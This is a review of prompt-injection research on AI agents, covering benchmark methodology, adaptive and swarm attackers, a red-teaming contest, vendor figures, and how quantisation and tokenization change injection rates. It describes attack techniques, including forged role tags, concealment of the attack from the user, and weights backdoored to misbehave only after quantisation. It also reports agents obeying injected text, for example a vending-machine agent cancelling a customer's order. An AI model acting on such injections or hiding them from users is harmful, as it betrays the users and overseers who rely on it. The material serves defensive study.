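These averages are fairly similar, but the two methods disagreed on 10.8% of trajectories in the full collection, which also included runs with defences. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, only the judge reported a compromise. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements by hand and found that the agent had often adopted the attacker's goal or begun to act on it without leaving the expected trace. When only the automatic check reported a compromise, the agent had usually taken an action required by its legitimate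 task that happened to match the pattern.

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4 had a lower rate than Gemma 3 12B with the judge (12.6% versus 18.7%) but a higher rate with the automatic check (19.6% versus 11.8%).

To check the judge, three people labelled 219 trajectories without seeing its verdicts. It missed 24 of the 60 that they considered compromised. The sample deliberately included many cases on which different model judges had disagreed, so this 40% miss rate probably doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. A majority vote of three judges from different companies found 95% of the compromised trajectories. The single judge was also somewhat inconsistent, giving the same answer on 90.2% of the 388 trajectories that it scored twice.

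### Goals that models reach without an attack

A model may give the output an attacker wants even without an injection. LongPIBench, by Liu and colleagues, has four tasks with long documents, which are reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising emails. The attacker wants a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for a paper, a "qualified" verdict for a candidate, approval for a code change, or a link in an email summary. A model might give any of the first three results on the document's merits, so the researchers also ran each task without an injection.

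The default model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave 3% of the papers a high rating without an attack and 100% with even the simplest injection, so almost all of the 100% is due to the attack. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes both without an attack and with the simplest injection. Reporting only the rate with the injection would make the attack appear to work more than a quarter of the time, although it had no measurable effect on the approval rate.

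A stronger injection raised GPT-4o's approvals to 34%. Each figure comes from 100 documents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of up to ±9.6 percentage points. The intervals for 27% and 34% overlap, and Liu and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from such small differences. None of GPT-4o's email summaries contained the attacker's link by chance, so even a few summaries with the link would be easier to attribute to an attack.

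### Why utility matters

An agent that returned an empty reply to every request would have an injection success rate of 0% but would be useless. Researchers therefore also report utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. AgentDojo measures utility both without attacks (benign utility) and with an injection present (utility under attack).

An attack may fail only because the model cannot carry it out. In AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. While writing InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues found that about 30% of their draft attacker instructions lacked a necessary detail, such as which currency to sell Bitcoin for. They rewrote these instructions because an agent would have asked for the detail instead of acting, and the test would have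 counted that as resistance.

Limits on the test can have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in INFUSE according to the model judge, at 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is robust, because a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops early may never reach the injection.

Utility under attack can reveal harm that the success rate leaves out. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of INFUSE trajectories, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of trajectories and still completed 94.3% of user tasks under attack, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would rarely notice the compromise.

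Repeated attempts can also affect utility figures. In *Learning to Inject*, GPT-5 nano completed 80.4% of user tasks without an attack and 90.2% with one. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute the rise to training their attacker to preserve the user's task. The attack also had up to 260 tries to find an injection that left the task intact, which may explain some of the difference.

### When can two rates be compared?

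Even a carefully measured rate covers only the kinds of attack in the test. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks and found that most were visible to the user, came in one piece, and took effect unconditionally. An injection that takes effect only when the user asks to pay an invoice would count as a failed attack in a test where the user only asks for a summary. A large number of attacks does not guarantee variety. One collection in their comparison has 208,095 different attack texts but only four scenarios.

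The choice of scenarios can change a success rate severalfold. To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues chose INFUSE tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, the average success rate on this subset was 58.2%, about three times the average for the full benchmark. The subset was a sensible choice for testing defences, but its rates are not comparable with those from the full benchmark.

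A defence's results on different benchmarks can also be difficult to compare. Liu and colleagues report that attacks on the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded 0% of the time on AgentDojo, 1% on InjecAgent and 78% on LongPIBench. They attribute the difference to longer documents and say they used the same attack throughout. But the LongPIBench figure matches the average of their results for a different attack, in which the injected text claims to come from someone in authority. The 78% may therefore reflect a stronger attack as well as longer documents.

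To make a success rate comparable with others, researchers should state:

- the exact model, the software that runs it as an agent, and any limits on steps or spending;
- the user tasks and attacker goals, and how they selected the combinations;
- where they put the injection, and how much ordinary text surrounded it;
- what the attacker knew, how many attempts it had, and whether it could learn from them;
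- every defence in use, including filters that a provider adds;
- who or what judged success, how partial successes counted, and how often the goal occurred without an attack;
- whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario, the number of each, the treatment of unusable outputs, and a confidence interval;
- utility with and without the attack.

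## What success rates do current studies find, and why do they differ?

Published attack success rates for a single model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, range from 0.7% to 34%. The lower figure comes from Google's own tests, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, report the higher one in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, where they gave an attacker up to 320 tries at each scenario. Both figures may be right, because studies differ in how strong the attacker is, how many attempts it gets and what its goal is, and each of these can change the rate a great deal.

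### Attacks written in advance

Static attacks are the weakest kind in common use. In 2024, they succeeded against GPT-4o in 92% of AgentDojo's Slack cases. By mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues, they no longer worked on the most capable new models. The attack success rate against GPT-5 on AgentDojo was 0.2%.

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every new model gets an almost perfect score. It can still expose an unusually weak model, but it can't show which of two strong ones is safer. Many designers of defences had the same problem, because they tested against static attacks and reported attack success rates near zero.

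### Attackers that respond to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, each with a method they thought likely to defeat it. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaking and the rest mainly to stop prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

In each attack, the attacker tries a batch of injections on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the highest-scoring injections to write the next batch. Either a person or a language model can do the rewriting, but an automated search produced all the rates in the table.

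| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
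| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and about 2% against Meta-SecAlign. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded against it in about three-quarters of cases, and most of the remaining protection disappeared when the attacker knew how it worked.

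Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take, so they gave the attacker plenty of it. The 96% rate against Meta-SecAlign therefore does not mean that 96% of hostile emails would get past it. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They argue that a test can show that a defence fails but never that it is secure, and that a failed attack is informative only if the attacker tried hard.

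They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together found a working attack in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined efforts of many people against one program, but it shows that the search missed working attacks.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran another contest in late 2025 with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

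Each of the 41 scenarios put an agent in the middle of a task and let the participant write part of the content it was about to read. In one, a user has asked for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing message. The goal is to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

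Participants could try an injection in a chat, read the response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divided the successes by all chats, for an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. The lower figure is closer to a rate per attempt, because abandoned chats were attempts too.

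Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge despite their different rates, and across all the models the correlation between that test and the success rate was weak enough to be due to chance.

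The requirement to hide the attack lowered all these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, giving the 8.5% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the attack in only 24% of such cases, so its rate without the requirement would have been roughly 2%. Attacks that the agent discloses afterwards can still harm the user, for example if it has already sent their files to a stranger.

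Attack success rates are much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that the organisers included in the results. They made about 12,000 attempts against it, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have been expected to break about 80% of the scenarios. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of scenarios where the model was unusually weak.

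Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew the exact action to aim for, while a stranger sending an email usually has neither piece of information. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and in a later comparison Kimi K2 was somewhat easier to attack without reasoning.

### The same attacks on newer models

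The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These rates are higher than those in the competition because the organisers reran only attacks that had already worked.

How often an attack transferred to other models depended on which model it had originally worked on. The few attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. A collection drawn mostly from attacks on less robust models, as this one was, can therefore make a strong model look almost immune.

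Newer models resist the collection much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45% of the attacks and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, followed 16%. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models followed less than 1%. The organisers had given each developer the attacks on its own models to help it improve them, so a low score may partly reflect training on similar text. The attacks are also now static, because the attackers wrote them for models that have since been replaced and could not revise them for the new ones.

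### What developers report

Developers publish injection success rates in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared two system cards from mid-2026. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments without the company's additional safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.7%.

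Anthropic's reported failure rate was eight times OpenAI's, but its test was also harder. Anthropic's attacker revised its injections in response to the model, while OpenAI used known attacks on a single kind of task. The rates therefore don't show that OpenAI's model was eight times as safe. VentureBeat also notes that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, scored 0.998 on OpenAI's test, which means the newer model failed about 18 times as often.

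OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for an email assistant, and it implies that about 2.9% of those attacks worked. It shows clear progress over GPT-5.5 only if the two tests were equally hard.

Google's 0.7% figure for Gemini 4 Argon is similarly difficult to interpret without details of the test. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's 217-page safety report, calls the model's resistance to injection "world class". It also complains that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that the new one always came out ahead, although its clearest example concerns flattery, not injection.

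Independent results support the high ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a model safety tracker that Gray Swan now publishes. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against the related Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

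Security vendors, unlike developers, benefit when attacks look effective. The vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The 2.5% success rate in Gray Swan's tracker contradicts this, unless PromptArmor wrote the claim before the tracker appeared.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

OpenAI has built its own attacker to make its models more robust. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that started as GPT-5.5 and learned to write injections by training against other models, the defenders, as they learned to resist it. In each round, software interrupts a defender's task and lets GPT-Red edit one thing the defender is about to read, such as an email or a search result. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before choosing one. It earns a reward if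 the final injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the comparable stage of training a recent commercial model.

When the researchers trained GPT-Red against a single defender, it tended to settle on a narrow group of attacks, so they gave it many defenders with different weaknesses. Variety seems to matter for defence as well. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks then broke the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 test tasks, and the other copy in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings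 of the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern in three of four such comparisons.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and the paper's results for this one model cover a wide range:

- None of the human attacks from the 2025 competition worked, apart from one that the automatic grader had wrongly counted as a success.
- When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for a copy of the competition's scenarios, its average success rate was below 4%.
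- On attacks, datasets and a whole field of work that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

The last set includes the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, because the researchers trained GPT-5.6 only on the weaker half. They also warn that some of the test cases are ambiguous or wrongly graded, so even a perfect model would not score 100%.

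Resistance to direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. Ye and colleagues had connected this kind of attack with role confusion. The improvement doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 recognises who wrote the text or has learned what such attacks look like.

GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. Shilov and colleagues trained one against GPT-5.6 Luna, a version of the model, and it achieved 36% of its goals in InjecAgent. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

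Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

### DeepMind's test with harmless goals

Kurakin and colleagues suspected that attack success rates on existing benchmarks were low partly because models refuse obviously harmful requests, whoever makes them. They therefore built scenarios in which the attacker wants something harmless but irrelevant to the user's task.

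The 100 scenarios draw on 249 simulated tools. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the agent also has tools for recording health data. The attacker controls part of the message that confirms the booking. The attack succeeds if the agent records a particular blood pressure and heart rate in its next step. The agent must call the right tool with nearly every detail exactly right, so a call with the wrong heart rate would count as resisting the attack.

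The attacker is a group of 16 agents, all running on the same language model. They share notes and scores, and each can test up to 20 injections on the defending model, for up to 320 queries per scenario. The researchers switched off the filters and other defences that Google normally runs around Gemini, so the results are for the models alone. The table shows attack resistance rates, so higher figures are better for the defender.

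| Defending model | Weakest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

The weakest attacker here ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the strongest on Gemini 4 Argon. The three models at the bottom are open-weight, but the researchers used them through hosted endpoints, so running on a laptop does not explain their low resistance. Low resistance is not limited to open-weight models either, since Gemini 3.6 Flash did no better.

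Changing only the attacker's model had a large effect. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, but when Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, the attacks succeeded in 13 of them within 150 queries. Average resistance across the seven defenders dropped from 42.1% against the weakest attacker to 23.1% against the strongest.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at other kinds of hacking also tend to be better at prompt injection, because the models that scored higher on a test of exploiting software flaws were mostly better attackers. But they compared only five attackers, and some of the differences are small. The paper also gives two different success rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, 11% and 17%, so a gap of a few points between two entries may mean little.

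### From 150 queries to 320

Gemini 4 Argon's two results against the strongest attacker make it possible to check whether the attacker improved during a scenario. If every query had the same independent chance of success, and 87% of scenarios survived 150 queries, the share surviving 320 would be

$$0.87^{320/150} \approx 0.74$$

The study found a success rate of 66%. The attacker broke 13 scenarios with the first 150 queries and 21 more with the remaining 170, which is more than it would have broken at a constant rate.

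Differences in difficulty between scenarios would have had the opposite effect on the result, as they did in the competition. DeepMind's scenarios all came from the same automated procedure, so they may be more alike, which would weaken this effect. The later queries may also have been better than the early ones because the agents could build on one another's results.

The evidence for learning within a scenario is limited, though. With 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around 66% is roughly 56% to 75%, which includes 74%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance fell from 34% to 10%, exactly as expected if the chance were constant.

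Letting the attacking agents learn from one scenario to the next had a much clearer effect. In the main tests, the agents began with a fixed record of approaches that had worked before. In a separate test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash starting with an empty record. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios after 150 queries when the record stayed empty, but in only 5% when the agents could add each success to the record and use it in later scenarios.

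A real attacker would keep notes. The 66% for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a test in which the attacker's record stayed fixed, so an attacker that went on learning might have broken more than 34 scenarios. But if the attacker learns during the test, the scenarios are not independent, and their order can affect the result.

### Why 0.7% and 34% can both be true

The number of attempts could account for much of the distance between Gemini 4 Argon's published rates. Gray Swan's tracker found that 15 attacks broke the model 2.3% of the time. At a constant chance per attempt, 320 attacks would break it

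$$1 - 0.977^{320/15} \approx 39\%$$

of the time, which is close to DeepMind's 34%. The match is partly luck, since the attacks and scenarios were different, but it shows that a reassuring figure and an alarming one may describe a similar level of resistance.

The attacker's goal probably matters too. GPT-5's results had already shown a gap of this kind between the harmless SEP probes and AgentDojo's injections. Kurakin and colleagues ran a small comparison on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, where the attacker wants something plainly malicious. An attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of them, compared with a success rate of about 89% for the same pair of models in the new scenarios.

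But in that comparison, the AgentDojo attacker also had 25 queries instead of 150, and Google's surrounding defences were on. These defences include classifiers that scan emails and web pages before the model reads them, and fixed rules about which addresses the agent may contact. Google says in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* that it needs such rules because no detector catches every injection. The study cannot show how much of the difference came from the defences and how much from the harmless goals.

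It is debatable whether harmless goals make a better test. They measure more directly whether a model obeys text it should only process. However, few attackers have goals like recording a stranger's blood pressure, and a model that refuses only harmful requests would still protect its user from many real attacks. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine steps that look harmless into a harmful result. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware. The researchers did not test such sequences, and an attacker would need every step to succeed.

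### Better models or easier tests?

The evidence for real progress comes from comparisons in which only the defending model changes. In DeepMind's test, the same attacker with the same 320 queries failed in 1% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 66% against Gemini 4 Argon. In an earlier comparison, reported by SecurityWeek, the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 after Google DeepMind began training Gemini on adversarial examples. Wallace and colleagues also found steady gains from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 when GPT-Red attacked each model.

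Saturation of the tests can't explain these results, because the attacks kept working on the older models. But it does explain why the lowest published rates are poor evidence of how many attacks remain undiscovered. Recent Gemini models follow under 1% of the attacks from the 2025 competition, yet a new attacker succeeded against the best of them in a third of DeepMind's scenarios. *The Attacker Moves Second* had found the same pattern in defences a year earlier, and an experiment described by Help Net Security found it in a small model. After the researchers improved that model's training, static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, while attackers with about 250 tries exploited up to 10% of its known weak spots.

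Attackers also improve, because they can use the new models. DeepMind's results include each Gemini model attacking itself, which roughly compares a defence with an attacker of the same generation. After 150 queries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. Resistance rose sharply with 3.7 Flash and has changed little since, given that each figure could be off by seven or eight points. Robustness against a fixed attacker has clearly risen, but it is much less certain that defences have improved faster than attacks since Gemini 3.7 Flash.

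Outsiders may not be able to use the strongest attacker as freely as DeepMind did, though. The researchers ran Gemini without the safety classifiers that might block requests for hundreds of injections. Open-weight models, which anyone can run without such controls, were far less successful attackers. In 150 queries, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke none. This gap will last only until someone releases an open-weight model that attacks as well as Gemini 4 Argon.

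## Does moving the same model to another host change its injection rate?

Kurakin and colleagues attacked the open-weight model Kimi K3 through a hosted endpoint, and their strongest attacker succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and run them locally. The same injections should succeed about as often there because the calculation does not depend on the computer's location, though in practice the downloaded copy's calculation may differ slightly.

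### The argument for independence

Let $s$ be a scenario, including the system prompt, the user's request and the ordinary text the model reads, and let $a$ be the injected text. The host's software turns them into a token sequence, $T(s,a)$. The average success rate per attempt is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\sum_{y} P_{\theta,\tau}\big(y \mid T(s,a)\big)\, S(s,y)\right]$$

Here $P_{\theta,\tau}$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ and sampling settings $\tau$ writes output $y$. $S(s,y)$ is 1 if that output achieves the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every possible output, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over scenarios and attacks.

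An agent repeats this calculation at every step, with the latest tool result added to the sequence. If the tools return the same text on both hosts, the argument applies to each step and therefore to the whole run. A filter that deletes a suspicious email changes $T(s,a)$, and one that blocks a tool call changes $S$.

The formula does not include the machine's location or owner. Two hosts with the same weights, numerical precision, chat template, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and filters therefore have the same expected injection rate against the same attacks, though their measured rates would still differ a little by chance.

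This argument is hard to dispute, but it is useful only when its conditions hold. If researchers found a repeatable difference in injection rate between two hosts, they would look for the condition that had failed rather than conclude that geography had affected the model. The practical questions are how often real hosts fail to meet the conditions and how much each failure changes the rate.

Some differences in input are easy to miss. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date, and Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to hold that date constant so that different runs would have the same input. A developer might also name the operating system or the user's home folder in an agent's system prompt. The prompt would then contain details about the host, which could affect the output like any other text.

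### Why identical requests can get different replies

Even with identical tokens and temperature zero, two machines may produce different text. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

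A model adds up many products, in an order that depends on the type and number of processors and how many requests the server batches together. Changing the order slightly changes the rounding errors, which matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, the software therefore chose a different word in each run, and everything after that word could differ too.

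The researchers ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit (BF16) arithmetic, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the deviation was zero. On a set of 500 problems, the BF16 deviation was only 1.04 points, so much of the larger figure probably comes from the small number of problems.

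Batch size is especially relevant to hosting because a busy provider processes many people's requests together, while a laptop with one user often processes one at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server's arithmetic can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in another batch.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes a model's decision to refuse a request. In the initial test of three small models, batching appeared to change 0.51% of the safety results when they were scored automatically. Kadadekar checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%.

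The changes had no consistent direction. An audit of the initial test found 26 changes towards unsafe replies and 18 towards safe ones. In a larger test of 15 models, batching turned 159 compliant replies into refusals and 81 refusals into compliant replies. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the cases that had seemed sensitive to batching, 22 changed again with standard software, but none did with arithmetic routines designed to give the same result in every batch.

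These tests concerned refusals, but the same rounding errors occur when a model reads an injection. The errors depend on the order of the additions, and there is no known reason for them to favour the attacker or the user. Still, the expected injection rates on two kinds of hardware may differ slightly because of them. With a fixed set of attacks at temperature zero, one machine might have a slightly lower rate every time, but nobody could predict which one.

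### Storing the weights at lower precision

People who run a model on a laptop usually download a quantised copy, in which each weight has fewer bits. This is a much larger change than a different order of additions. A typical 4-bit copy divides the weights into groups, each with its own scale, and stores each weight as one of 16 values on its group's scale. This shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4.5. Some providers also quantise the models they host, so quantisation does not neatly separate local models from hosted ones.

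Quantisation changes $\theta$, so the argument for equal rates no longer applies. Kaya tested how it affects three small models' responses to harmful requests. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 34.8%. The other two models showed no significant change on these prompts. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original, while quantising Llama did not change its rate.

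The 8-bit copies behaved more like the same model on different hardware. Between 65% and 93% of their replies differed from the original's by at least one token, and a model judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts. But the changes largely cancelled out, and the overall rate never changed significantly. Someone comparing a handful of replies from two hosts would have seen many differences and might have wrongly concluded that one host was less safe.

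Kaya also investigated why the 4-bit copies had shifted. Random errors of the same size shifted the models in both directions, with an average shift close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the shift, so the effect came from the particular pattern of errors and not just their size. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M from the program llama.cpp, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5, so knowing that a host uses 4-bit weights is not enough to predict how the model will behave.

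In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found a similar contrast among 51 combinations of model and format. In seven of 11 copies made with two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while measured text quality held steady or improved. In the copies made with Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format, a judge's estimate of the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points. The llama.cpp formats are common on personal computers, so in this comparison the typical laptop copy kept its refusal rate more stable. However, none of the models had much more than 7 billion weights, and larger ones may respond differently.

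Servers can also save memory by quantising the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of harmful requests without this quantisation, 65.0% at 4 bits, 76.6% at 3 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits. Even within one model, the effect did not grow steadily as precision fell.

These results are all about refusal, but an injection may ask for something no model would normally refuse, such as forwarding an email. A quantised model might become worse at tracking the user's task, which would help the attacker. It might also become worse at writing tool calls, which would lower the attack success rate without making the model more trustworthy. The second effect may be small at 4 bits, since *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds that most 4-bit copies follow instructions about as well as the originals. None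 of these studies compares injection rates at two precisions, so the direction and size of quantisation's effect on those rates are uncertain.

An attacker could also exploit the difference. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes a search for a single string that the full model refuses but its 4-bit version complies with. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an attack in which someone publishes weights that behave normally until a user quantises them. In tests on Qwen3.5-4B, this attack never succeeded at 16-bit precision and always succeeded after quantisation, so testing the original weights would not have revealed it. One quantised agent misused a tool after an ordinary web search, with no injected text.

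### The same text as different tokens

Of the serving choices measured, tokenization has the largest effect on the injection rate. When an attacker forges a role tag in an email, the host's software may encode it as the single reserved token used for genuine tags or as several ordinary tokens, and the logs look the same either way.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both encodings on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted a single harmful action. The forged tags in the injection closed the tool result and opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction. Splitting a tag into ordinary tokens makes the sequence longer, so the researchers lengthened the comparison prompts by the same amount.

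| Model | Success rate with reserved tokens | Success rate with ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% |

Two servers could therefore run the same weights, receive the same email and have injection success rates almost 60 percentage points apart. This is compatible with the argument for independence, because the model reads different tokens on each server. Qwen3-8B was the exception because it often inferred from the text alone that a new message was meant to begin. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it acted, its rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8%. Reserved tokens also raised the injection success rate on AgentDojo's complete tasks, by 10.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B.

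Someone who moves a model may change this setting without noticing. By default, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, turns a forged tag into the reserved token. An option in the widely used Hugging Face tokenizers produces ordinary tokens instead, but only for tags that the model's configuration lists as special. The researchers found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models. In 33 of them, the option did not cover the tags around tool calls and tool results, the ones an indirect injection would most naturally imitate.

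The gap is much smaller for an attacker who can adapt. The researchers searched for other spellings of the tags, and the best one succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 92.2% of the time with the protection on. With it off, the best attack succeeded 98.0% of the time. So a tokenizer setting can make one host look far safer in a test with static attacks while giving little protection against a persistent attacker.

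### Wrong and altered templates

The chat template usually comes with the weights as a separate piece of code, and a user who converts or repackages a model can easily end up with the wrong one. The model then receives role tags that differ from those in its training. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* cites earlier work in which such differences made models easier to steer past their safety training, and other work in which altered separators between roles made models worse at their tasks. These findings suggest that a wrong template could raise the injection rate if the model no longer distinguishes the roles, or lower it if the model stops producing usable tool calls.

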